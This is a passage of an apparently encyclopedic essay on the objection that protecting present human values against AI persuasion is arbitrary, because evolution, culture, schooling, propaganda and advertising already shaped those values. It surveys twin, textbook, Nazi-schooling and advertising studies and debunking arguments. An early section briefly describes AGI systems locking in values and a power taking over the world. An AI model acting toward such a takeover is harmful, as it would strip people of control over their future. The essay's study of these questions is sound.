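# Is Protecting Present Human Values Arbitrary If They Were Never Freely Formed? The No-Pristine-Baseline Objection

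## What is the objection, and what is it an objection to?

The no-pristine-baseline objection is an argument in moral philosophy against the proposal that people should commit to their present values now, before artificial intelligence becomes persuasive enough to alter them. Objectors point out that evolution, upbringing, schooling, propaganda and advertising have already altered those values, mostly without anyone's agreement, and ask why the values people happen to hold this decade should be the ones that last. "Values" here means what people care about for its own sake. For example, someone who supports rent control so that poor families can live decently values decent lives for those families and believes, as a factual matter, that rent control helps. The objection concerns only the value.

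The proposal to protect present human values responds to an understandable worry that AI will change them. A forum post, *AI models inherently alter "human values"*, argues that any person or machine that restates human values reshapes them, and that AI models are a special case because they can represent institutions and borrow the prestige of science. One model could then influence the values of an enormous number of people. Dale and Saad observe in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that technical proposals for AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act on an intended set of values, often presuppose that human values are the right target. But this can become circular, because a system that gives people what they want while also influencing what they want may end up satisfying wants it helped create. It is therefore natural to want to fix the target values before AI systems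 can change them.

To freeze a set of values is to fix it so that later people or institutions cannot change it, or can do so only with great difficulty. Writers on the subject also call this lock-in. Anyone who proposes a freeze treats people's present values as a baseline against which later influence counts as distortion. A pristine baseline would itself be free of manipulation and unendorsed influence.

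### Freezing as a possibility and as a recommendation

People have long tried to fix values for their descendants through constitutions, scriptures and endowments, but the descendants have often departed from them. Some researchers argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, would change this. They argue that digital error correction, with copies kept in many places, can preserve a detailed specification of someone's values for millions of years. The specification could even be a working mind, human or artificial, that later administrators consult about cases its makers never imagined. Human institutions rely on staff whose aims differ from the founder's, but AGI systems could do all of an institution's work. If some of those systems' values shifted over time, the institution could start a fresh copy with the original values and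 let it judge. If the institution also had unchallenged military and economic power, it could keep rivals from displacing it. The argument assumes that people have learned to give AI systems the goals their designers intend. It concerns only whether values could be fixed for that long, and leaves open whether anyone will try to do so or should.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a related case in his book *What We Owe the Future*, and the economist Robin Hanson disputes it in a review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. Hanson points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly, and software often changes greatly too. Immortality alone therefore does not keep values fixed. On Hanson's reading, MacAskill's argument requires a power that keeps its own values steady and also takes over the world. Hanson doubts that AI capability will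 leap suddenly enough to make such a takeover likely.

In the same review, Hanson describes freezing as something people want. He thinks a great many of them believe they know which values are best, fear that those values would lose an open competition, and so favour regulation that limits competition and value change. He names nobody, and MacAskill does not fit the description. MacAskill would spend centuries, if necessary, debating how to live before anyone made an irreversible choice, and he would lock in some institutions only to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

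The no-pristine-baseline objection is to the recommendation that we protect present human values. The objector does not dispute that AGI could hold values fixed for a million years, or that this would be a catastrophe.

### Why an anti-realist might want to freeze values

Whether freezing values looks sensible depends a good deal on what you think moral claims are about. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone values. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Debate* on whether morality is objective argues that realism is almost certainly right if there are reasons to care about things, and those reasons don't depend on what you actually care about. Moral anti-realists deny realism, and on most versions of their view, what matters depends on the attitudes of those who value things.

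A moral realist has an obvious reason to leave values open to change. Present people may be wrong about morality, as defenders of slavery were, and freezing their values would make the error permanent, whereas later changes might come from discovering moral truths.

An anti-realist cannot say quite the same. New facts can still correct beliefs about means. A woman who opposes a vaccine because she falsely believes that it harms children will drop her opposition when she learns the truth, but she will still care about children's health. On the anti-realist view, though, no fact could show that this concern is itself a mistake. If her great-grandchildren stop caring about children's health, it will not be because they learned something she missed. Their values will have changed, and by her own values the change is a loss, so she would seem to have every reason to prevent it if she could.

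Such change is usually called value drift, meaning change in values over time that is not the discovery of a truth and that earlier holders may not welcome. In the simple account given in Hanson's *On Value Drift*, what happens in any region of space and time depends on the preferences and power of the actors who can influence it, and on the constraints the universe imposes. People may accept changes that come from new constraints and still worry about changes in who has influence and what those actors value. Hanson writes that values have historically drifted in something like a random walk, a path in which each step goes in a random direction. In the simplest such walk, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Hanson therefore sees no obvious limit to how far values can drift, and concludes that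 anyone whose regard for other people's values falls fast enough as those values get further from their own should expect the values of the far future to be very wrong.

Anti-realism does not force anyone into this position. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky distinguishes a "moral super-anti-realist", who cares only about what is moral by the arbitrary standards of the present, from a "quasi-realist", who does not think morality is objective but still cares what a later self would think after more learning and reflection. Karnofsky is a quasi-realist and calls super-anti-realism silly. A freeze makes the most immediate sense for the super-anti-realist, but even a quasi-realist has grounds for suspicion about the future. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong copy argues that quasi-realists should not defer to future societies, because the moral ideas that flourish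 there will be better than today's in some ways and worse in others.

If values merely wander, then talk of decline seems as misplaced as talk of progress, which is a problem for anyone who wants to freeze values on these grounds. A commenter on *For the past in some ways we are moral degenerates* argues that values that had drifted away from ours would be different but no worse. The anti-realist can answer that they would be worse by present standards. The objector then asks why present standards should be the ones that count, given where they came from.

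### The argument, premise by premise

In full, the objection runs like this:

1. Influences that nobody endorsed, among them natural selection, culture, schooling, propaganda and advertising, produced the values people now hold.
2. Influence of this kind is what supporters of the proposal call corrupting when it comes from AI.
3. No earlier state of anyone's values was free of such influence.
4. Only a state free of corruption would have a claim to protection that other states lack.
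5. So to choose the present state for protection is arbitrary.

Premise 1 depends on what "endorsed" means. To endorse a value, or the way one acquired it, is to approve of it when considering the relevant facts. A man who grew up in a devout family may endorse both his faith and the way his parents taught it to him, although he could do neither at age four. Premise 1 might mean only that nobody consulted people when their first values were formed, which is close to trivially true because infants can't be consulted. Or it might mean that people would object to the process if they saw it clearly, which needs evidence about particular people and particular influences. The objector has to use the same meaning in premise 2. If supporters of a freeze fear AI influence because people would reject it on learning how it worked, then the fact that nobody consulted those people as infants is a different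 complaint.

Premise 3 rules out an obvious reply to the charge that advertisers have shaped present values. A supporter of the proposal might suggest going back to the values of 1900, or to those of a village that advertising never reached. The objector answers that schoolmasters, preachers and newspapers influenced people's values in 1900, that elders influenced the villagers' values, and that both groups inherited inclinations shaped by natural selection.

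The conclusion does not follow without premise 4. The first three premises show that every available state fails a certain test, but something else might still favour one state over another. Someone might reply that present values are less corrupted than whatever would replace them, or that they have a different kind of claim, such as being the values of the people who have to make the choice. Premise 4 rules out both replies, and it is easy to assume without noticing.

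### Three conclusions that do not stand or fall together

People who raise the history of human values in this debate may be after any of three conclusions.

The conclusion that freezing is *arbitrary* depends on all four premises. If premise 3 were false, and some earlier state of values had been clean, the present would be a bad choice, but there would be a good one that supporters of the proposal could try to restore.

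A complaint that freezing *preserves the work of past manipulators* requires much less. It needs only a version of premise 1 that says some of the influences were deliberate manipulation by people with their own purposes. This excludes natural selection, which has no purposes. Suppose a government spends thirty years teaching schoolchildren to despise a minority, and falls the year before the freeze. The freeze would make that contempt permanent, so the government would achieve its aim even after losing power. This complaint would be serious even if a pristine baseline existed somewhere in the past, and even if there were excellent reasons for choosing the present. But it applies only to values that manipulators influenced. A mother's love for her children, for example, presumably owes very little to manipulation.

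The third conclusion is that future AI influence would be *no worse than what came before*. It depends on premises 1 and 2 but not on 3 and 4, and premise 2 has to be stronger than it looks. Besides being the same kind of influence as advertising, AI persuasion must be no faster, no more precise and no more concentrated in a few hands than earlier influence, or those differences must not matter.

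Which of these views someone accepts makes a practical difference. Someone convinced only that freezing values is arbitrary can still fear AI persuasion as much as before, but has lost a remedy for it. Accepting that AI influence is no worse than schooling removes the fear, and with it the motive for a freeze. This latter view is hard to reconcile with the complaint about past manipulators. Anyone who minds that propagandists shaped present values presumably thinks manipulation is bad, so its long history does little to justify more of it.

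### Who has argued something like this

Hanson has come closest, though his subject is the contrast between human and artificial successors. In a passage of *On Value Drift* that has circulated in forum discussion, he writes that human cultural plasticity already allows people to hold a very wide range of values, with no obvious limits, and that he sees no reason for people who worry about drift to focus especially on AI. He grants that AI may speed up change, and that faster change makes drift worse for people who discount the future at an intermediate rate. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the makers of an AI system learn little from training it about what it will later want. Hanson replies that the same reasoning would count against any descendants whom selection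 or training had changed, including human ones. To those who say that AI values would change faster, he answers that cultural change is fast too, and that he is not sure why clock time should matter. These arguments support the conclusion that AI influence is no worse than earlier influence, but Hanson does not go on to argue that protecting present values is arbitrary.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the history that Hanson relies on. On this account, human values have changed dramatically, mainly through competition, contingency, and economic, social and technological change rather than through rational reflection. The process would continue without AI, so people ten generations from now would hold values very different from ours, and would not have reached them by doing more philosophy. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overstates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be, on reflection,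 by the modern world. Premise 1 depends on how far the historical evidence supports Hanson, which is an empirical question.

Ben Garfinkel, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, points out that nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, that slavery would become common or that social hierarchies would become rigid. He argues that no generation really gets to choose the future as long as competition is strong or random drift is substantial. The fear that AI will make humanity "lose control" of its future is therefore, in his view, less clear than it sounds. His argument resembles premise 3 in implying that people never had what they now fear losing, though here that is control over events rather than freedom from influence. But Garfinkel says he does not agree with the main thesis of Hanson's post on drift, because human biology gives people strong biases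 toward certain values, and AI systems need not share them.

The charge of arbitrariness appears most plainly in a related dispute. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett describes the attempt to privilege human values over AI values as "largely arbitrary and baseless, from an impartial moral perspective". He compares AI systems to human children, who receive some control of the future although they may not share their parents' exact values. Barnett compares humans with machines, whereas the no-pristine-baseline objection compares people living now with later people whose values AI may have changed. He also argues there from impartiality rather than from the origins of human values, so someone who rejected impartiality as a standard could still find the argument from origins troubling.

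## How much of what people value was shaped by forces nobody chose?

The objection's first premise includes the factual claim that natural selection, culture, schooling, propaganda and advertising produced the values people now hold. Nobody can rerun history without one of these influences to see what people would have valued instead, so researchers compare groups that had more or less of it, such as twins who share more or fewer genes, students who started school just before or after textbooks changed, and Germans who grew up on opposite sides of a border. These comparisons cannot detect an influence that reached everyone equally, however strong it was, because they only reveal differences between people.

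Most of the studies also measure something other than values. Some record purchases, which reflect tastes, and others use survey answers, which rarely separate values from factual beliefs.

### Twins, and what heritability means

Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, genes must account for any extra resemblance between identical twins. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in some population that goes with genetic differences among them. The simplest estimate of it is twice the gap between two correlations:

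heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

Suppose identical twins' scores on a conservatism questionnaire correlate at 0.60 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.35. Heritability is then 0.50.

*Genes, Culture and Conservatism* reports from earlier research that the conservatism scores of identical twins in Australia correlated at 0.60 for men and 0.64 for women. A large study of twins and their relatives in Virginia put the heritability of conservatism at 0.65 for men and 0.45 for women, and a Minnesota study of twins raised in separate homes put it at 0.56. A later analysis, reported by the science news site ScienceNordic, pooled more than 12,000 pairs of twins from nine studies in Australia, Hungary, Denmark, Sweden and the United States, and found a genetic contribution to almost every measure of political ideology. A direct search through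 the genomes of more than 11,000 people found no single variant with a statistically reliable effect, presumably because thousands of variants each contribute a tiny amount.

One of the older studies covered ages from 9 to 75 and found signs of genetic influence only after about 20. Perhaps people who leave home choose friends, jobs and newspapers that suit their temperament, and those choices then shape their politics. If so, some of the influence counted as genetic reaches people through their surroundings. Critics of the method also worry that parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones, which would inflate the estimate. This concern applies less to the Minnesota twins, who grew up apart.

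Even a correct heritability estimate is easy to misread. Almost everyone is born with two legs, and most people with fewer lost one to accident or disease. The heritability of leg number is therefore close to zero, even though genes are why people have legs. Parents' love for their children may be similar. If nearly all parents feel it, twin studies can't show where it came from. *Missing compared to what?*, a critical review of heritability research, describes a team that reported a significant genetic component in all four personality measures it studied. Twenty-four years later, one member wrote that the structure of personality is not the immediate consequence of either genetic or environmental factors.

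A heritability of 0.5 for conservatism doesn't mean that half of anyone's conservatism is genetic, or that natural selection favoured conservatives. The figure also depends on the population studied. If every school in a country taught the same contempt for a minority, the schools would create no differences between pupils in that attitude, so a twin study there could yield a high heritability for it even though every pupil had learned it at school.

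### Kindness as an accident

Objectors who appeal to evolution mostly have in mind the values humans share, and the evidence here rests on argument rather than experiment. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares trace kindness to a shortcut early hominids used to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Other hominids' brains were complicated, but each hominid had a similar brain and could use it as a template by imagining being the other person. On this account, hominids came to feel some of what they imagined others feeling, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. Friendship, romantic love and family love then blurred into a general goodwill, because these feelings evolved before hominids were clever enough to work out explicitly whom it was advantageous to help. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine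 aliens who became good at mathematics earlier, and whose loyalties follow the exact percentage of ancestry they share.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer this account as a guess and expect the real story to be more complicated. But premise 1 requires only that nobody chose for kindness to evolve, which is true whether evolution was bound to produce it or did so by luck. The stronger claim, that kindness was an accident, matters to Yudkowsky and Soares because they want to know whether other minds, including AI systems, would also end up kind.

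### Medieval marriage rules

Yudkowsky and Soares add a cultural accident to the biological one. They think it ahistorical to deny that Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and gave them equal status, helped end slavery, and they doubt that humanity would have abolished it whatever course history had taken. This is hard to check because we have no other history to compare with ours.

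In *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019) argue that the Western Church, the branch of Christianity that became Roman Catholicism, made Europeans more individualistic by breaking up their clans. From late antiquity on, the Church banned marriage between increasingly distant relatives, eventually including sixth cousins. It also acted against polygamy and legal adoption, promoted marriage by choice and often required newlyweds to set up their own household. On this theory, people who could no longer rely on a large, close network of relatives had to deal with strangers, and they came to value independence more and obedience less.

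The team compiled 24 measures of psychology and behaviour. Some are close to values, such as how much tradition matters to people and whether they think children should learn obedience, while others are much less so, such as how many parking tickets each country's UN diplomats left unpaid in New York. Across countries, the number of centuries under the Western Church correlated at 0.63 with an index that combines 17 of the measures. Another 500 years was associated with a shift of between 0.80 and 1.15 standard deviations in four of the measures, including trust in outsiders and attachment to tradition. Time under the Eastern Church, which never adopted such broad bans on cousin marriage, showed no such pattern. Within Italy, provinces with twice the rate of cousin marriage donated about 8 fewer bags of blood per 1,000 people, against an average of 28.

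Countries differ in many ways besides their church history, so a more convincing comparison is among adult children of immigrants who grew up in the same European country. Those whose mothers came from places with longer exposure to the Western Church were more individualistic, less conformist and readier to trust strangers. But in this comparison, an additional thousand years of exposure was associated with a shift of only 0.16 to 0.29 standard deviations. The questions differed from those in the comparison between countries, so the two sets of numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of the difference between countries comes from something other than what parents pass on. The marriage rules may have worked mainly through institutions that emigrants leave behind, or other features of the countries may explain part of the correlation. Schulz and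 colleagues acknowledge that the causal link is difficult to put beyond dispute without a decisive natural experiment.

If they are right, the influence was large, has lasted for centuries, and was unintended. Nobody in the year 1000 was trying to make Europeans more willing to trust strangers. On their account, the medieval Church acted as it did because it had become obsessed with incest.

### Textbooks in China and classrooms under the Nazis

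Governments have often set out to change what people think. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new textbooks in different provinces in different years. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used this timing to separate the effect of the books from other changes in the country. If students in a province that had switched differ from slightly older students there, and provinces that had not yet switched show no such gap, the books are the likely cause. They surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University and read government documents to establish what the reform was for.

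The reform often moved attitudes as the government intended. In a summary that the economist Chris Blattman quoted in a blog post, students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, were more sceptical of free markets, and had different views about political participation and democracy in China. The evidence on behaviour was mixed. These are mostly changes of belief. A student who decides that officials are trustworthy, or that markets often fail, may want the same things for the country as before and have changed their mind only about how to get them. The respondents also belonged to a small elite, and they had left school too recently for the survey to show whether the effect lasts. Blattman comments that China is only fine-tuning what Americans and Europeans have done for decades. He offers no evidence, but if he is right, the premise covers the values of liberal democracies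 too.

*Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) examines the effects of Nazi indoctrination half a century later. It uses two rounds of a national survey, from 1996 and 2006, with about 5,300 respondents in 264 towns and cities. It classifies respondents as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most extreme answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims for financial gain. Among Germans born outside the 1930s, 3.6% met this definition. Those born in the 1930s, who were between 6 and 15 when the war ended, were 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it, after adjustment for education and other characteristics. Their rate was more than double that of people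 born in the decade before and of people born in the decade after, so old age can't explain the difference.

Men born in the 1920s are an exception. They also went through Nazi schools and youth organisations, yet they were not unusually likely to be committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical of them volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had especially high casualties. As evidence, they show that fewer men of that generation survived in places with more anti-Semitic activity.

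Schools were probably the main channel of indoctrination, though the evidence is indirect. The Nazis changed schooling everywhere, so Voigtländer and Voth could not compare towns with and without the changes. They found that the number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and party members in a town did not predict how much more anti-Semitic its young people had become, and inferred that school and the Hitler Youth, which were universal, accounted for most of the change. Earlier voting did predict it, and indoctrination produced many more extremists where anti-Semitic parties had done well between 1890 and 1912. Across all ages, nearly 8% of respondents from the third of districts where those parties had been strongest were committed anti-Semites, compared with just over 2% in the weakest third.

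This is a large effect to find fifty or sixty years after the regime fell. Even so, about nine in ten people from the most affected generation were not committed anti-Semites when surveyed. It is harder to say whether the indoctrination changed their values. The three questions are about beliefs, but a broader measure also covers equal rights, intermarriage and Jewish neighbours. On that measure, the 1930s generation scored 0.35 points higher on the seven-point scale, against an average of 3.15 for everyone else. The survey data can't show whether these attitudes depend on false beliefs. Someone might oppose equal rights for Jews only because of such beliefs, and then learning the truth could still change their mind. But contempt can persist after people stop believing the reasons they gave for it, and then it is a value in the sense that matters here.

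The effect also spread beyond the people taught in those classrooms. In towns where indoctrination had produced the most extremists, people born after 1945, and even after 1975, were more anti-Semitic than expected from the town's earlier voting record.

### East Germans after reunification

In *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln studied whether four decades of communism had changed what East Germans expected from the state. They used responses from a large panel survey in 1997 and 2002 about who should be responsible for the financial security of the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. East Germans, especially older ones, favoured the state more than West Germans did. The gap narrowed between the two surveys, and they calculated that it would close in 20 to 40 years at the same pace.

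The convergence has since slowed. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2023) added a third round of answers from 2017, for a total of almost 25,000 people. In 1997 East Germans had been between 14.8 and 17.8 percentage points more likely, depending on the question, to hold the state wholly or mostly responsible. By 2002 the gap had shrunk by 3.6 to 6.5 points. By 2017 the total reduction since 1997 was still only 4.4 to 11.5 points, and part of it came from West Germans moving towards the Eastern view. At the slower pace, East and West would take another 98 years to agree about the sick and 208 to agree about people who need care. These are straight-line projections and are no more reliable than the first one.

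On average, the answers of individual East and West Germans did not converge significantly after 2002, and any narrowing of the gap came mainly from younger people replacing older ones. Even among Germans born in the 1990s, those whose parents had lived in the East were more likely to favour the state, wherever they lived themselves.

Other researchers dispute parts of this. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln acknowledge that one study using a different survey found rapid convergence and no difference among younger cohorts. Critics also argue that the two parts of Germany already differed before they separated, and that the people who left the East before 1961 were not a random selection. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that the gap is wider among people who lived longer under the two systems, which older regional differences would not explain. Current circumstances also matter. When they accounted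 for higher unemployment in the eastern states, the estimated effect of an East German background fell by roughly a quarter to a third.

It is also unclear how much of the remainder propaganda caused. In a passage in the National Bureau of Economic Research's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln allowed that it could come from indoctrination in schools or be "simply due to becoming used to an intrusive public sector". Data in *How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution?* (2025) make the second explanation, or something like it, more plausible. In 1997 Turkish immigrants in West Germany also favoured state responsibility more than West Germans did on most of the same questions, although Turkey never had a communist government. The answers also don't show what people ultimately care about. Someone may want the state to look after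 the sick because she feels solidarity with them, or because she thinks private insurers will cheat them.

### Television advertising and the diamond ring

The diamond engagement ring is a common example in arguments that advertisers shaped our values. In the usual telling, the diamond company De Beers and its advertising agency persuaded Americans, from the late 1930s on, that a proposal required a diamond, and the custom soon seemed traditional. If that is right, the campaign changed a custom and a taste. Men already wanted to show commitment, and the campaign changed their idea of what would show it. The story is also famous because the campaign worked, and people rarely tell stories about campaigns that failed.

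Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, estimated the elasticity of sales to television advertising for 288 brands, meaning the percentage change in sales when advertising rises by one per cent. These elasticities were substantially smaller than those in earlier research, and a sizeable share were negative or statistically indistinguishable from zero. For more than 80% of brands, a small increase in advertising cost more than it brought in, and the advertising as a whole paid for itself for only a third. An earlier version of the paper noted that many brands did better with their advertisements than they would have done without them, so the advertisements did have some effect.

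That is good evidence that advertisers can't easily manipulate viewers, at least for established brands. It is much weaker evidence about values. Sales of one brand of soup reflect tastes. Readers of the economist John Kenneth Galbraith might suspect that a century of advertising has made everyone more acquisitive, but estimates made brand by brand would not detect such a change, because it would affect the customers of every brand.

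### Does "manipulated" describe all of this?

We know without these studies that infants had no say in their values. There is almost no evidence for the stronger reading of premise 1, that people would object to the process if they saw it clearly, because none of these researchers asked respondents what they thought of how they had acquired their attitudes. We can only guess at their reactions. Many Germans born in 1935 must have been appalled to learn the purpose of their schoolbooks, and some probably changed their minds. An Italian who discovers that she trusts strangers partly because medieval bishops feared incest will probably be amused and keep trusting them.

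Only some of these influences were deliberate manipulation. The Nazi curriculum, the Chinese textbooks and the soup advertisements clearly were, though some were far more dangerous than others. The East German case counts only to the extent that school lessons, rather than daily life in a state that provided for everyone, shaped people's views. Natural selection and the marriage rules don't count, so the influences with the widest reach are mostly ones that nobody was directing. Deliberate influence had the most effect when a dictatorship controlled the schools and taught children what many of their neighbours already half believed. It had little effect when a brand bought more television time. The claim that propagandists and advertisers produced most of what people value goes well beyond the evidence.

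The German studies pose a problem for anyone who hopes to protect only the values that didn't come from manipulation. People born after 1975 never sat in a Nazi classroom, and Germans born in the 1990s never lived under communism. If they still absorbed something of those regimes, they got it from parents and neighbours who were mostly bringing up children in the ordinary way. A value that a propagandist planted can therefore reach a grandchild even if nobody in the grandchild's life manipulated anyone.

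## Does a bad origin count against a value?

Economists argued about this in the mid-twentieth century in relation to consumer goods. John Kenneth Galbraith asked why a country as rich as the United States should still treat higher production as urgent. The standard answer was that people still wanted more things. In *The Dependence Effect*, Galbraith (1958) replied that a person's wants are urgent only if they are "original with himself", and that in a rich society the process of satisfying wants increasingly creates them. People come to want what their neighbours have just bought, and producers advertise to create demand for what they make next.

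Galbraith imagines a man whom demons attack every morning, making him crave silk shirts one day and chamber pots another. Anyone would applaud an effort to find him these things. But if he had bred the demons himself, and each effort to satisfy them made them more active, he might wonder whether he should get rid of some demons instead of looking for more goods.

Galbraith's argument is mostly about how production can be justified, not about the origins of wants. He grants that a want with a bizarre or even immoral origin may still deserve satisfaction. He denies only that anyone can defend production by pointing to wants that the same production created. Suppose a firm's advertisements make a million people crave a gadget, the firm sells it to them, and the craving stops. The buyers are back where they started, except that they have paid for the gadget. But Galbraith also argues that if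 advertisers can talk people into a want, it can't be very urgent, because a hungry man doesn't need to be told that he wants food. This second argument is much weaker. Governments have had to run publicity campaigns to make parents want the diphtheria vaccine, which matters a great deal to a child who would otherwise catch the disease.

Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted that society creates most wants but denied that we can infer anything about their importance from this. He thought the only innate wants were probably those for food, shelter and sex. Nobody wanted novels before there were novels, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him. Schools deliberately try to give children a taste for literature. If a want were worthless because its suppliers had created it, then literature, music and painting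 would be worthless too.

Hayek is right that an acquired want can be as important as an innate one. His example of Austen also shows what was wrong with the gadget, whose buyers would have been just as well off with neither the craving nor the gadget. Someone who has learned to love Austen and can read her books is better off, by her own standards, than if she had neither the taste nor the books. Suppliers created both wants, so the difference must lie in how each want affects the people who have it.

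Hayek concedes that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want. But he thought no producer could, because each competes with all the others and because consumers learn far more from one another than from any seller. The small effects that Shapiro and colleagues found for television advertising support his view. Chirat (2024), in *Consumer Sovereignty in the Digital Society*, argues that online advertising based on people's behaviour strengthens Galbraith's case.

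The concession is a little surprising, because if it doesn't matter that a want is acquired, it is unclear why it should matter that one firm produced it on purpose. Hayek doesn't explain. Perhaps he thought that a want fully determined by a seller would be evidence of what the seller had in stock, but not of what was good for the buyer. He would then be objecting to control by an interested party, and the objection would not apply to Austen's readers. We would still need a way to distinguish such control from ordinary influence.

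Douglas (2016), in *Contrived desires, affluence, and welfare*, defends Galbraith against Hayek by reading contrived wants as mistakes about what people really prefer. Douglas also uses this reading to defend the economist A.C. Pigou's argument for redistributing wealth. Critics had objected that Pigou needed to compare one person's satisfaction with another's, which nobody can prove. Douglas argues that the case for redistribution doesn't need this comparison if some of a rich person's wants are contrived. Chirat (2020), in *A reappraisal of Galbraith's challenge to Consumer Sovereignty*, thinks Galbraith meant instead that all wants come from social life and that some are more urgent than others. On either reading, a want is not inferior merely because someone picked it up from other people.

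### The genetic fallacy and Joyce's pill

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without looking at the reasons for it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, illustrates this with the theory that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from his agonising skin disease, which is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the theory is true, anyone who wants to refute those ideas has to find something wrong with Marx's arguments.

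But sometimes the origin of a belief does count against it. The philosopher Richard Joyce asks us to imagine discovering that a belief came from a pill. In the version that Dale and Saad use, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to produce exactly that belief. Baobabs might still be native to Australia, but you no longer have any reason to think so, because the pill would have worked just as well if they weren't. Philosophers call such a discovery an undercutting defeater. It removes the support for a belief without providing evidence for the opposite.

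A debunking argument tries to show that some real belief is in the same position. Kahane sets out the general form:

1. A certain cause explains why someone believes a claim.
2. That cause is "off track", meaning that it does not lead people to the truth about such claims.
3. So the belief is unjustified.

Premise 1 requires the off-track cause to explain the belief so fully that it leaves no room for anything that would have led the person to the truth. Having an irrelevant cause is not enough, because every belief has some. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but this is no reason to doubt relativity, because his lack of musical talent only led him to a subject in which he then found evidence and arguments. Marx's illness might likewise have led him to look for good reasons, and he might have found some.

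Moral beliefs are unusually vulnerable to debunking arguments because the reasons for them soon run out. Asked why pain is bad, most people can only say that it obviously is. If the cause of that impression has nothing to do with whether pain is bad, they have no other reason to offer. But evidence that people came to value loyalty through a disreputable process is not evidence that loyalty is worthless, and contempt for loyalty may have an equally bad origin. Debunking present values therefore does not support whatever values a persuasive AI would put in their place.

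The pill example is about a belief, which a fact about baobabs makes true or false. To use the same argument against a value, the debunker needs something that could make the value correct or incorrect.

### Street's dilemma for realists

Moral realists think there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone values. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that evolution's influence on our values creates a problem for this view. Her argument covers all claims about what is good or what anyone has reason to do, not only moral ones.

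It starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. People nearly everywhere think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. They could in principle have thought the reverse. But a creature that saw danger as a reason to go ahead, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have walked off cliffs and killed its young, so it would not have passed on those inclinations. Chimpanzees also seem to feel that a chimpanzee who has groomed them or shared food deserves something in return.

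Street claims that selection shaped people's basic inclinations rather than finished moral opinions, and that those inclinations then influenced the judgements people reached through culture and reflection. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might often have felt called on to kill another man's children, and women might not have held it against them. Human morality would presumably have been very different, however carefully people had thought about it. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and relies only on the outline.

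The realist now has to say how these evolutionary pressures are related to the moral truth. If they are unrelated, relying on our evolved values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. So many moral views are possible that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the ones that helped our ancestors to breed were also the true ones. The realist would have to conclude that most of our values are probably mistaken.

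A natural objection is that people can change their values through reflection. They have spent thousands of years thinking about ethics, and have rejected many of the inclinations they started with. Street agrees that reflection has had a large influence, but points out that people can only assess a moral judgement by relying on other moral judgements. Someone who gives up a prejudice because it is unfair is relying on a belief about fairness. If evolution contaminated all moral judgements, that includes the ones people use to correct the rest.

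The realist can say instead that there is a relation, because natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis with a simpler rival. On the rival account, people who judged that they should look after their children did look after them and so left more descendants, whether or not the judgement was true. Street calls this the adaptive link account, because the judgement links a situation to a response that helps the creature reproduce.

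Street thinks that the adaptive link account is clearly better. It doesn't need independent moral truths, and it explains why the judgement helped, which the tracking account leaves unclear. An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but moral truths pose no such physical danger. The adaptive link account also explains more. Humans have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, and many people now think that this is wrong. The tendency makes sense if it helped people to favour relatives and likely allies. A realist who rejects it can hardly say that it evolved because people were tracking a moral truth.

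Street argues that we should give up realism because it is too implausible that our values are mostly mistaken. Joyce draws a more sceptical lesson from a similar argument. As Kahane explains, Joyce thinks that moral claims purport to describe facts independent of our attitudes, so he concludes that no moral belief is justified. He suggests that people might keep morality as a useful fiction.

The sceptical conclusion would also weaken the realist's usual reason for leaving values open to change, because later values are no more likely to be right than present ones unless something that responds to moral truth shapes them.

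### How realists reply

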